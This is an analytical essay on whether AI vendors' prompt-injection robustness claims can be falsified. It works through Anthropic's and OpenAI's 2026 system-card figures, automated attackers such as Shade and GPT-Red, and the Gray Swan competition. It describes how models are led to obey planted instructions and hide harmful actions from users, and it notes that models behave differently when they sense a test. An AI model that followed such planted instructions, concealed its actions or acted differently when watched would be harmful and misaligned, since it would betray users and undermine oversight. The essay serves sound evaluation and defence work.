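# What a Falsifiable Robustness Claim from an AI Vendor Should Contain

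## What makes a claim about robustness testable

Companies that sell AI models, or products built on them, publish robustness claims, which are statements about how well the models withstand deliberate attack. These claims may appear in the technical document released with a new model, on a sales page or in a contract. The attacker may be a user who wants help that the model should refuse, a stranger who hides instructions in a web page that the model will read, or a rival who wants to copy the model. Customers read these claims before they give a model access to their email or payment systems, and they usually cannot run the tests themselves.

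An outsider can check some of these claims and not others, and much of the difference lies in the wording. Here are two sentences that a vendor might write about a browser assistant, a product in which a model reads web pages and acts on them for its user:

- "Our model resists prompt injection."
- "In version 4.1 of our browser assistant, an attacker with ten tries per task gets the assistant to obey a planted instruction in at most 2% of tasks."

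(Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them.)

Suppose an outsider takes version 4.1, sets up 500 tasks of the kind the vendor describes, allows ten tries at each, and counts the tasks in which a planted instruction worked. If the vendor's 2% figure is right, the count should be about ten or lower. A count of twenty or more would occur by chance less than once in 200 such tests, so a count of twenty would be strong evidence against the figure. It would not refute the claim "our model resists prompt injection", because the vendor could truthfully reply that the model resisted on the other 480 tasks. The vendor could reply the same way if the count were 200, perhaps adding that last year's model did worse.

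Read strictly, "resists" means that no injection ever works, and a single successful injection would refute the claim. But hardly any vendor would stand by the strict reading once somebody produced one, and the vendor can choose which reading to defend after seeing the result.

### Falsifiability, and why "secure" is a special case

A claim is falsifiable if it names in advance an observation that would show it to be false. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that a theory no conceivable event could refute was not scientific. The 2% figure may be accurate and still be falsifiable, because some possible test results would count against it. However, a rate is a statement about probability, and no finite count strictly contradicts a probability, since even twenty broken tasks in 500 could be very bad luck. The vendor and tester therefore need to agree before the test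 on how many broken tasks would refute the claim.

In computer security, even a clearly worded claim can be impossible to test. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, divided all systems into those that will avoid bad outcomes and those that will not. A successful break-in shows that a system belongs to the second group, but no observation can show that it belongs to the first, because a system with a clean record may still be broken into later. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record does not show that the password is secure, nor does it refute a prediction that somebody will guess it, unless the prediction includes a date.

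This asymmetry means that nobody can refute the statement "you need measure X to be secure". A refutation would require a system that lacks X and that we know to be secure, and we never know that any system is secure. But one successful attack refutes the statement "measure X is enough to stop this attack". Herley worried mostly about the first kind of statement. He argued that password rules and similar advice pile up because new attacks can justify adding a measure, but no possible evidence can justify removing one.

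Vendors of AI models more often make the second kind of claim, or the softer claim that some new protection improves security. Herley's analysis applies to these claims too. If attacks succeed as often after the improvement as before, its defenders have several excuses. Perhaps the protection is a backup, like a lifeboat, which makes no difference until the ship sinks. Perhaps attackers found an easier route, or the attack is so rare that the effect would show only across millions of users. Any of these may be right. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, so that the claim is false if those conditions hold and no difference appears. The conditions must be concrete. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because whoever defends the claim can always dispute whether the attacker was motivated enough.

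The browser-assistant claim meets this standard because it promises much less than "secure" does. It specifies an attacker who can plant text in pages, a budget of ten tries and a success rate, so anyone with the product can test it this week. "Secure" also covers future attacks, so a test that finds nothing cannot confirm it. Even if 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, since at that rate a run of 300 failures turns up about one time in twenty. A vendor cannot safely promise "never" either. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it.

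A bounded claim can be provable without predicting real harm, a problem Herley also identified. If a password counts as more secure the more guesses it withstands, one can prove that long passwords are more secure, but the proof has no bearing on whose accounts will be robbed. Similarly, a 2% failure rate on test tasks does not mean that 2% of customers will be harmed. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reduces the matter to three questions: what exactly someone is claiming, what they actually tested, and what evidence connects the two. A bounded claim answers the first two well. The third remains hard to answer, and a vendor who moves from "2% in our test" to "safe for your mailbox" is claiming more than it tested.

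Bounded claims can also become outdated. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that the assessment may change when new attacks appear or the developer trains the model further. They add that tests may miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time, money or luck would find. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, modelled on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as support for moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating. A claim therefore needs a version and a date, because without them the vendor can always answer a bad result by saying that the outsider tested something else.

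### The main classes of attack

"Attack" covers several different things, and a model may resist one well and another badly. The NIST taxonomy is the closest thing to an official vocabulary for them. Its latest final edition is from 2025. A draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), came out on 9 November 2026, and NIST is taking comments on it until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft concentrates on agents, which are systems in which a model uses tools to take actions as well as answering questions.

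Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker wants and partly by what the attacker controls. Some attackers can only send the model messages. Others can influence the documents the model reads, its training data, or its weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The definitions in the table follow the 2025 edition, while the examples are invented and deliberately silly.

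| Class | How the attack works | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user gets past the limits that the developer has set on the model's output | A pupil gets a homework tutor to hand over the finished essay that it should withhold |
| Direct prompt injection | A user's text overrides instructions of higher standing, such as those of the company that built the application | A customer gets a shop's very formal assistant to answer like a pirate |
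| Indirect prompt injection | A third party puts instructions in material that the model reads | A recipe page contains a hidden line, and the assistant ends its summary with praise of turnips |
| Data poisoning | The attacker controls part of the training data | Someone fills web pages with an invented nickname for a town, and a later model repeats it as fact |
| Model poisoning | The attacker tampers with the model itself before others adopt it | A free model names its uploader's football club as the world's best whenever a certain word appears |
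| Data extraction | The attacker gets the model to give up text from its training or its hidden context | A user gets a model to recite an obscure poem from its training data word for word |
| Model extraction | The attacker learns about the model's design or weights by sending it queries | A researcher works out the size of one of the model's internal layers |
| Fine-tuning circumvention | The attacker trains the model further until it stops refusing | The owner of a downloaded copy retrains it until it no longer declines to give away film endings |

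These categories overlap more than a table suggests. A jailbreak and a direct prompt injection both come from the user, and one message can be both if it overrides an application's instructions to get forbidden output. In an indirect injection, the attacker is someone outside the conversation, and the victim is often the user, whose private email the assistant might forward. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can pass off one as the other. They compare it to a decades-old flaw in databases, where text that a visitor typed into a form could run as a command.

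For an outsider to be able to refute a robustness claim, the vendor has to name the classes of attack it covers. Even "prompt injection" can refer to more than one. A good result against users who type odd requests is no evidence of robustness to planted web pages, and a good result against both is no evidence of robustness to retraining. Retraining matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker who has the whole model can run it without the vendor's surrounding protections. The vendor also has to state whether the attacks came from a fixed list or from someone who adapted them to the defence, because defences often look strong until someone tries a type of attack that the vendor didn't foresee.

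### The bare model and the finished product

Most of what vendors publish about attacks appears in system cards. A system card reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards when the model is released; a model card is similar but usually shorter. Neither has to follow a common format, so two cards can report "attack success rates" that measure different things. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report on accountability by NTIA, a US government agency, one commenter ranks the lack of a standard reporting framework among the greatest barriers to holding AI developers to account.

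One such object is the bare model, which a tester queries directly. Another is the product that customers use, where the vendor may have added safeguards such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, limits on the number of queries, and staff who watch for abuse and close accounts. These can lower the attack success rate a great deal, but the size of the reduction has to be measured. Suppose a bare model follows 10 of 100 planted instructions, and the vendor adds a filter that catches nine planted instructions in ten. If the filter's errors are independent of the model's, one instruction in 100 gets through. If wording that gets past the model also tends to get past the filter, the filter might stop only five of those ten, and five in 100 get through. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a detection system may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors.

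A product can also be less robust than the model inside it. Connecting a model to a mailbox or a tool that runs code gives attackers a new way to reach it with planted text, and a successful attack can do more harm than producing bad text. A refusal rate measured in a chat window therefore does not carry over to the product. A company that buys access to the raw model and builds its own application needs the bare-model number, because the vendor's consumer safeguards may not be included, while someone who subscribes to the finished assistant has more use for the product number. A card that reports only one of these numbers can mislead readers who assume it is the other.

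*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report should state whether the testers examined the model or its scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. The report should also state whether the safeguards were on, how much time, money and computing power the testers had, and when the result will go out of date. The paper scores 20 evaluation reports on leading systems, from 2023 to February 2025, by how fully they covered such points (0 for nothing, 1 for a minimal account, 2 for a full one). The average score was 1.25 for what the testers had evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the heading that includes how a developer chose and paid its testers. These are the researchers' own ratings, they concern evaluations in general and not only robustness, and they don't cover later reports. The low score for access and resources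 still matters for robustness claims, because that heading includes both the state of the safeguards and the attacker's budget, and readers can hardly test a reported success rate without knowing both.

### How many published claims an outsider could check

Two audits from 2026 quantified the problem. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Chaudhury devised a six-field rubric to assess whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because their wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was incompletely described, or outsiders lacked access to the setting in which the developer had run the test.

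The second audit, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, is larger and addressed a slightly different question. It rated claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) on a three-point scale that followed principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The 412 claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and 24 reports of HELM, a set of standard tests that originated at Stanford.

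| Claims in Mahule's audit | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims had the weakest support, with slightly more of them unsubstantiated than well supported. Safety is the category closest to robustness, but neither audit gives a separate figure for claims about resisting attack.

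Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and its sample of 61 claims is small. Even if those claims were a random draw from everything developers publish, the true share could lie anywhere between about 13% and 33%, and claims from the same document probably share its faults, which would widen the range. Mahule's larger sample gives a narrower interval for the well-supported share, 33.5% to 42.8%, but that interval accounts only for sampling error. It does not account for the raters' judgement, which matters because four in ten claims fell in the middle category and many of them were borderline. Neither abstract identifies the raters or reports how often they agreed. Mahule's sample also includes HELM reports, which outside evaluators write, and Hugging Face model cards, which anyone can post, so its figures do not isolate claims made by vendors.

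The 21% and 38.1% figures can differ because a claim can be well supported without being directly verifiable. A card may back a claim with a respectable table of results but omit what an outsider would need to repeat the test. Conversely, a precise claim with a full procedure may turn out to be false when somebody runs the procedure. Of the faults that Chaudhury lists, ambiguous wording would take a vendor almost no effort to fix, and an incomplete procedure perhaps a few more pages. Lack of access is harder to fix because the outsider needs the version that the vendor tested, in the same configuration, and permission to attack it.

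## Anthropic's prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 5

Section 5.2 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports how often attackers got the model to obey planted instructions, how many tries they had, and how much the company's safeguards helped. Outsiders cannot check most of this robustness claim, and less than six weeks later Anthropic published very different numbers for the same model.

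The claim covers only indirect prompt injection through the emails, web pages and files that an agent fetches while it works, which Anthropic calls tool results. An attack succeeds if the model follows the planted instruction as if the user had given it. The claim does not cover text that users type or paste in themselves.

### The three tests

The coding test had 40 scenarios, and the computer-use test, in which the model operates a graphical interface, had 14. The attacker in both was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that uses search, trial-and-error training and human insight to improve its attacks. Shade had 200 tries at each scenario. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before running it against Opus 5.

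Anthropic built the browser test itself. Professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) supplied the attacks for 129 web environments, with ten tries at each. Anthropic kept only environments where the model always sees the attack, and a program inside each environment checks whether the injection worked. For the two Shade tests, Anthropic does not describe how success was determined.

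| Test | Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Broken scenarios, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Broken scenarios, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
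| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

These rows are for models with "thinking" on, so they reason at length before acting. In the table's coding and computer-use tests, "safeguards" means probes, which inspect tool results and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In the browser test, it means auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

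Opus 5 did much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on all three surfaces, but some of the gap may come from the attacker's training. Anthropic does not name the earlier models Shade was trained against for the coding test. If they included Opus 4.8 or a closely related model, the attacks were better suited to Opus 4.8 than to Opus 5.

### Why 0.56% of attempts can break a third of the scenarios

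The coding result includes two rates that are easy to confuse. The attempt-level rate was 0.56%, meaning about 45 of 8,000 attempts worked. The scenario-level rate was about a third, meaning at least one of the 200 attempts worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

If every try had the same 0.56% chance of success, independently of the others, a scenario would survive all 200 tries with probability 0.9944^200, or about 33%. At least one try would have succeeded in the other 67% of scenarios, or about 27 of the 40. This happened in only 13, so the successes must have clustered in some scenarios.

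Computer use is a more extreme case. About 15 of the 2,800 tries succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. If the tries had been independent, the successes would have been spread over roughly nine scenarios. The 0.54% average is therefore of little use to anyone, and for a customer whose setup resembles the scenario where attacks succeeded, the relevant rate is 7.5%.

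Clustering also means that the average can't be used to predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve. If tries were independent, a 0.56% success rate would break more than 99% of the coding scenarios after 1,000 tries at each. But if the 27 surviving scenarios are truly resistant to this attacker, the number broken stays at 13 however long it keeps trying. An older result shows how inaccurate the independence formula can be. VentureBeat reported that attackers got through to Claude Opus 4.6, in a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of the time on a single try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. If the tries had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth.

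The rate a customer needs depends on the attacker. Someone who hides an instruction in a public web page gets perhaps one try at each agent that visits, so the attempt-level rate is the closer guide. The scenario-level rate is closer for an attacker who can keep sending documents to one company's agent, but the scenario counts are small. Even if the 14 computer-use scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, one broken scenario would be compatible with as many as a third of real tasks being breakable.

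### What zero successes in 1,290 tries shows

With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on this result.

A run of failures does put a ceiling on the true success rate. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to find the p at which that chance drops to 5%, and to treat any higher rate as implausible:

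(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With n = 1,290, the ceiling is 0.23% per attempt.

That calculation treats all 1,290 attempts as independent, but they came in groups of ten against the same environment. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded but broke only 11 environments, whereas independent successes would have broken about 40. If ten attempts at one environment tell us little more than one does, the test contains 129 independent observations, and the ceiling rises to 3/129, or 2.3%. The higher figure is safer to quote. The true rate may be far below it, but this test cannot show that.

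Even the 2.3% ceiling applies only to attacks and pages like those in the test. Anthropic chose the test environments rather than sampling them at random from the web, so there is no statistical basis for applying the ceiling to whatever a customer's browser agent encounters later.

It is also unclear how much Opus 5 contributed to the zero, because auto mode stopped nearly every attack on two other Anthropic models. Auto mode cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to one success in 1,290 tries, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Against Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell from 29.7% to zero. The Opus 5 result is therefore better evidence for auto mode than for the model.

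A robustness claim should also give the version of the safeguards. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Opus 4.8 in May gave an attack success rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them, across 129 browser environments. In July Anthropic repeated the 31.5% but put the figure with safeguards at 0.08%. The company does not explain the difference. It may have tested newer safeguards, in which case both figures could be right.

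Anthropic's staff made broader claims than the card supports. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Without safeguards, that was true in the computer-use test and on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, but the existing Claude Sonnet 5 did better in the coding test, where 0.31% of attempts against it succeeded, and in the browser test, where 0.93% did. The card claims only that Opus 5 is the most robust *Opus-class* model.

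In a longer version of the quotation, in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Cherny adds that with probes and auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the success rate "drops to ~0". But the July card reports results with auto mode only for the browser. For coding, it reports results with probes alone, and attackers still broke four of 40 scenarios. In August, Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) highlighted an outside researcher's report of a successful injection in the setting Cherny described. One success does not refute "~0", however, because Cherny gave neither a number of attempts nor a threshold.

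### Who gets the safeguards, and what an outsider can check

The browser test ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can operate a browser for its user. Anthropic says that auto mode is available in all its products that use its Chrome connectors, and that the probes run in "many" of its products. It does not promise either to companies that build their own applications on the model through the API. Unless such a company has confirmed that it gets the same protection, or has built its own, it should plan for attacks to succeed in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of 129 environments.

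Anthropic reports no browser figure for Cowork users who have not switched on auto mode. Cowork always runs the probes, so the column without safeguards doesn't apply to any of its users, and the other column describes auto mode. The true rate for users with probes but no auto mode could be anywhere between the figures in the two columns. The other tests don't narrow that range much. The probes removed about two-thirds of successful attempts for Opus 5 in coding, but less than a third for Opus 4.8 in computer use.

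Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers of auto mode "independently", because the probes inspect inputs and the classifier inspects outputs. Testing whether the layers' errors are independent would require results for each layer alone and for both together, but the browser table contains only the combined results.

An outsider can check the product. Anyone with Cowork can plant instructions in their own web pages, switch on auto mode and count how often the model follows them. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, shows that outsiders can build such tests with realistic business tasks and automatic checks of whether the attack worked.

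But a bad result in such a test would not show that Anthropic's figure was false, because "no attack succeeded in our 129 environments" describes a test that has already happened. Refuting it would require rerunning that test or inspecting its records, and the card does not include the environments, the attacks, the 54 Shade scenarios or the trained attacker. Anthropic has a fair reason to keep these private, since published attacks can help real attackers and can also leak into training data and spoil the test. It could still turn the result into a testable prediction by defining the kind of page and attacker for which the zero success rate should hold, and the failure rate it would accept as a refutation, but the July card defines neither.

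### Was the test harsher than real life?

Anthropic responds to such worries by saying that its tests are harder than real conditions. It calls the threat model "deliberately permissive", because the attacker optimises against the test scenarios and gets many tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and repeated tries raise the chance of detection.

Both points are reasonable, and 200 tries at one target is a lot. But in other respects the tests were easier for Opus 5 than real attacks would be. The coding attacker practised on earlier models and then used those attacks on Opus 5, whereas a real attacker can pay for access to Opus 5 and practise on that. The browser attackers had ten tries per environment, whereas Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 in an earlier browser test of Claude Opus 4.5. The argument about detection is also in tension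 with the card's own warning that one planted page can compromise any agent that reads it. An attacker who gets one try at each of 10,000 strangers has 10,000 tries without any of the strangers seeing a suspicious pattern. Anthropic was still setting up its bug bounty for Opus 5, in which outsiders attack the live model.

The best evidence is in the card that Anthropic published on 1 September for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The card includes Opus 5 for comparison. Gray Swan had by then built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The scenarios and the number of tries did not change.

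| Opus 5 in coding, with thinking | Successful attempts, no probes | Broken scenarios, no probes | Successful attempts, probes on | Broken scenarios, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July card | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| September card, older attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| September card, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The middle row also reflects a change in the setup. Anthropic's products screen requests for dangerous cybersecurity content and hand the ones they catch to Opus 4.8, and the September tests included this fallback for the first time. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests in Opus 5's run. Weighting the two models' July rates by that split gives about 4.2%, so the fallback could explain the whole rise from 0.56%. The safeguard against cybersecurity misuse made the product more exposed to prompt injection, an effect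 the July figure left out because it covered only the bare model.

The fallback cannot explain the bottom row, because Anthropic confirms that the stronger attacker also broke Opus 5 itself. Anthropic regards this attacker as "highly permissive" and doesn't expect such rates in the real world. That seems right, since the attacker was tested on the same 40 scenarios it had trained on, but so was the older attacker. Both had the same access and budget, and the main difference between them was skill. So the July figure depended heavily on how good Shade was that month, and a threat model can allow an attacker many tries and a lot of information while the attacker is still fairly weak.

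The stronger attacker also changed the comparison between models. In July, Anthropic described Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 as having similarly low attack success rates in coding. The new attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 with thinking and 90.93% against Opus 5. The fallback makes that comparison harder to interpret, since it did not affect Sonnet 5 in the older attacker's run, but a customer who had read the July table as a near-tie would have been badly misled. To its credit, Anthropic published the worse numbers itself and will now use the stronger attacker as its main coding test.

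### What later cards changed

In the September card, Anthropic also corrected its July results for Opus 5 "without thinking" on coding and computer use. Gray Swan had found that thinking was on in those runs because a default setting had changed. For computer use, Anthropic had originally reported a rate of 0.39% without thinking, with one of 14 scenarios broken. The corrected run gave 3.57%, with four broken. The added fallback is very unlikely to explain the increase, because the rate with thinking on fell from 0.54% to 0.18% over the same period. A customer who had turned thinking off to save time or money would have relied on a figure about nine times too low.

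The browser test shrank from 129 environments to 110, and Anthropic stopped calling it adaptive. According to the new description, the attacks were first generated against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied to later models. The test is therefore static for Opus 5, since nobody adjusted the attacks to the model or to auto mode. It is unclear from either card whether the July attacks were generated the same way. If they were, the result of zero in 129 shows that auto mode stops attacks designed for an older model, but not what an attacker who had studied auto mode could do. The new result for Opus 5 with auto mode was zero in 110, which puts the ceiling at 2.7% of environments.

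Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic reports that the new model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weakness as text that users paste in themselves, such as a supplier's email that an employee copies into the chat. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the things developers need to handle.

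The safety summary in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) omits the caveat and describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". That description is fair if prompt injection means instructions in tool results, as it did in the July card. But most customers would probably also count a malicious email that an employee pasted in, and for them the description is misleading.

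The most recent models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, from 9 November. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, they are the same underlying model, and Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists prompt injection as section 5.2 of their card too. Any rate for this pair has to specify which of the two Anthropic tested, because the safeguards can matter more than the model. When the stronger Shade attacked Fable 5.1, every successful attack came through the fallback to Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. (Those requests were the ones that the cybersecurity screen had let through, so they may have been the milder attacks.)

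Evaluation awareness could also distort the newer models' results, whatever attacker or budget the tests use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures on how often a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. In Anthropic's general audits of model behaviour, this happened in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Those audits did not test prompt injection, and Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. But a model that recognises a prompt-injection test may be less likely to follow a planted instruction than it would be in a customer's inbox, and the measured attack success rate would then be too low.

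## OpenAI's changing tests, and one benchmark that gave a model two scores

OpenAI kept changing how it tested its models against prompt injection in 2026. In April it reported one score against known attacks. It added a harder test in July and an automated attacker in August, then retired the two older tests in September. Its main model that summer, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failure rates from 0% to 27%, depending on who attacked it and how they counted failures.

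### How GPT-5.5 went from 0.963 to 1.000

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) has one row of prompt-injection results. The test used known attacks against connectors, which let a model read services such as a user's email or calendar. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, so about 37 attacks in 1,000 worked. GPT-5.4 had scored 0.998, or about two successful attacks in 1,000. OpenAI did not comment on the drop.

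OpenAI previewed its next models on 26 June, with the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and fully released them on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the full release, lists a connector score of 1.000 for GPT-5.5. Some of GPT-5.5's other scores also changed, mostly for the worse, while GPT-5.4's stayed the same.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.4, April card | GPT-5.4, July card | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card |
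|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks on connectors | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| Mental health conversations | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.820 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.915 |
| Self-harm conversations | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.937 | 0.868 |

OpenAI's only explanation is a general note that its figures for older models come from "recent snapshots", meaning recent saved versions, and may vary slightly from those in earlier cards. A drop from 37 failures in 1,000 to fewer than one is more than a slight variation. If the snapshot is the cause, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 substantially after launch, in a way that fixed the connector problem but made the model worse at sensitive conversations.

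The test may have changed instead. The unchanged GPT-5.4 scores don't rule this out, because OpenAI seems to have copied the older columns from the April card without rerunning the tests. On disallowed content, all 24 scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match that card to three decimals, even in the hate category, which OpenAI had just merged with another one. A new grader or new settings could therefore have affected only the scores for GPT-5.5 and later models. I don't know which explanation is right, and only OpenAI can settle the matter.

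OpenAI's newest model does worse than its predecessor in the April table, but no model does in the July table, so a reader who sees only the July table will not learn about the drop. Neither score is falsifiable as it stands, because OpenAI could answer any bad result by pointing to another snapshot.

The problem grew in August, when OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the update, helps by labeling the two versions by month. OpenAI also ran the safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most people use ChatGPT that way. The August Sol's score of 1.000 on connectors therefore covers one of two models with the same name, at one setting. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since listed October updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

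### From known attacks to GPT-Red

The July card also introduced stronger attacks on web search and function calling, in which a model uses software tools that a developer has defined. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910, the cheaper Terra and Luna models scored 0.946 and 0.897, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.697. OpenAI left the cell for GPT-5.5 blank, so readers could not compare the new models on this test with the one most customers were about to replace.

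On 3 August OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked against Sol. Indirect injections worked most often against Sol, the flagship, at 3.77%, compared with 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* how OpenAI built the attacker. GPT-Red starts as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trains against a group of defending models. It may change one tool response, or a few unimportant files, in the defender's task. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did, and revises the attack before submitting a final version. Training rewards GPT-Red for a valid attack that works, and rewards the defender for resisting and finishing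 its original task. After training, GPT-Red got an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it, so the model may have learned only to resist GPT-Red's attacks. To guard against this, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these held-out attacks, well below the score of 1.000 on connectors.

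In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked each model afresh in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, and succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. This is probably the source of the 3.77%. The precautions are real, but GPT-5.6 had still been exposed to many earlier attacks from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues also concede that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

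OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. OpenAI dropped the connector test and the search and function-calling test on the grounds that recent models had saturated them, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. That was plainly true of connectors, but 9% of attacks in the search and function-calling test had still worked against Sol in July, and OpenAI published no Astra score to show that this test had become too easy.

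Anthropic has retired a test for the same reason. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that Anthropic replaced Agent Red Teaming (ART), a Gray Swan benchmark, in the Opus 5 card because Claude models had nearly saturated it. Progress on such tests can be quick. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100.

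A test that every new model passes is no use for ranking them, so it makes sense to remove it from the headline table. But it can still show when a model has got worse. GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 on connectors, which would count as saturated by most standards, and the next model scored 0.963. If OpenAI had retired the test after GPT-5.4, nobody outside the company would have seen the drop.

### How Gray Swan built its benchmark

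Both Anthropic and OpenAI now report results on Gray Swan's indirect prompt-injection benchmark, which grew out of public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first competition. The project involved UK and US government institutes and several AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

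Each of the 41 scenarios specified a user's task, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action. In one, the harmful action was for an assistant sorting email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The agent then had one turn to fall for the attack or resist it. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

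In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid what it had done. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed this from the user. An agent that took the harmful action and then admitted it counted as having resisted.

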